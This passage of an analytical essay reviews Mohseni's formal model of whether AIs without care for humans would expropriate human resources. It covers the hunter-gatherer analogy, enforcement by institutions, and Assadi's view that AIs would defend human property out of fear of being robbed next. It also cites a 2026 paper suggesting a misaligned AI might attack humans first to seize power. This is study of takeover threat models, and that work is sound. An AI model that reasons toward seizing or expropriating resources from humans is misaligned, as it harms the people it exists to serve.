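Mohseni and Yudkowsky are right that losing little by leaving humans their resources does not give an AI a reason to do so. But if the AI would lose little, even a small penalty for robbing humans is enough to make leaving them their resources worthwhile. The reply is therefore decisive only if robbing humans has almost no adverse consequences for the AI.

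Barnett argues that AIs could leave humans alone, as most people today leave hunter-gatherers alone because they are not in the way. Mohseni agrees that if AIs took nothing from humans, humans would keep what they had before. The relationship would no longer benefit both sides, but it would not harm humans. Humans would be worse off only if AIs wanted the same resources, as an AI with insatiable goals would. The comparison with hunter-gatherers is only partly reassuring, because British colonization nearly wiped out the Aboriginal people of Tasmania in the nineteenth century.

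A last objection is that institutions will protect people whatever AIs want. Mohseni answers that if AI remains a tool, the stronger party is whoever controls it, and α measures how much those people care about everyone else. If AIs are independent, someone has to enforce the laws that restrain them after humans have lost their leverage. He thinks enforcement must then come from either another AI, whose care for humans matters, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

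### Can one AI stand in for many?

That last reply leaves out a third possibility, that AIs enforce the law to protect themselves. Assadi expects them to defend human property because they fear being robbed next, not because they care about humans. Most of Mohseni's results treat all AIs as a single party, which has no other AIs to fear.

This does not weaken Mohseni's argument about trade. Whether united or divided, AIs would lose interest in human work once they could do it better themselves, and Assadi's argument doesn't rely on that work. But Mohseni also claims that without leverage, humans can stay as well off as before only if AI cares about them. This begs the question against Assadi, because setting γ to zero rules out punishment by other AIs as well as by humans.

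His results about several AIs do not fill the gap, because the AIs in them never rob one another and so have no reason to fear being next. They only compete for human partners, share the burden of supporting humans or lose resources to inspectors. The inspectors come closest to Assadi's idea. If AIs punished anyone who robbed humans, the expected penalty would only have to exceed the share that law-abiding AIs leave to humans to deter robbery.

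We can still use the model to work out how strong Assadi's mechanism would have to be if we count the reactions of other AIs as part of γ. For a fully independent AI, those reactions would have to destroy more than 20 percent of its output when *x*ₕ is 0.2, but only slightly more than 1 percent when *x*ₕ is 0.01. Assadi makes much the same comparison, in which an AI weighs the human share of wealth against the added risk to itself.

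Treating AIs as one party would be reasonable if most of them were copies of one model or worked for one developer, as Mohseni points out, or if they could make binding promises to each other. It would be misleading if many AIs had different owners and goals and could not be sure which of them would be expropriated next.

Having many AIs could also make matters worse. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) suggests that one of two misaligned AIs might attack humans first to gain an advantage over the other. It conjectures that some conflict is unavoidable if even one of several AIs has an incentive to seize power, but it gives a proof only for the case of a single AI. Whether any of them has that incentive depends partly on how the others would respond, and neither model derives that response from the AIs' own fear of being robbed.
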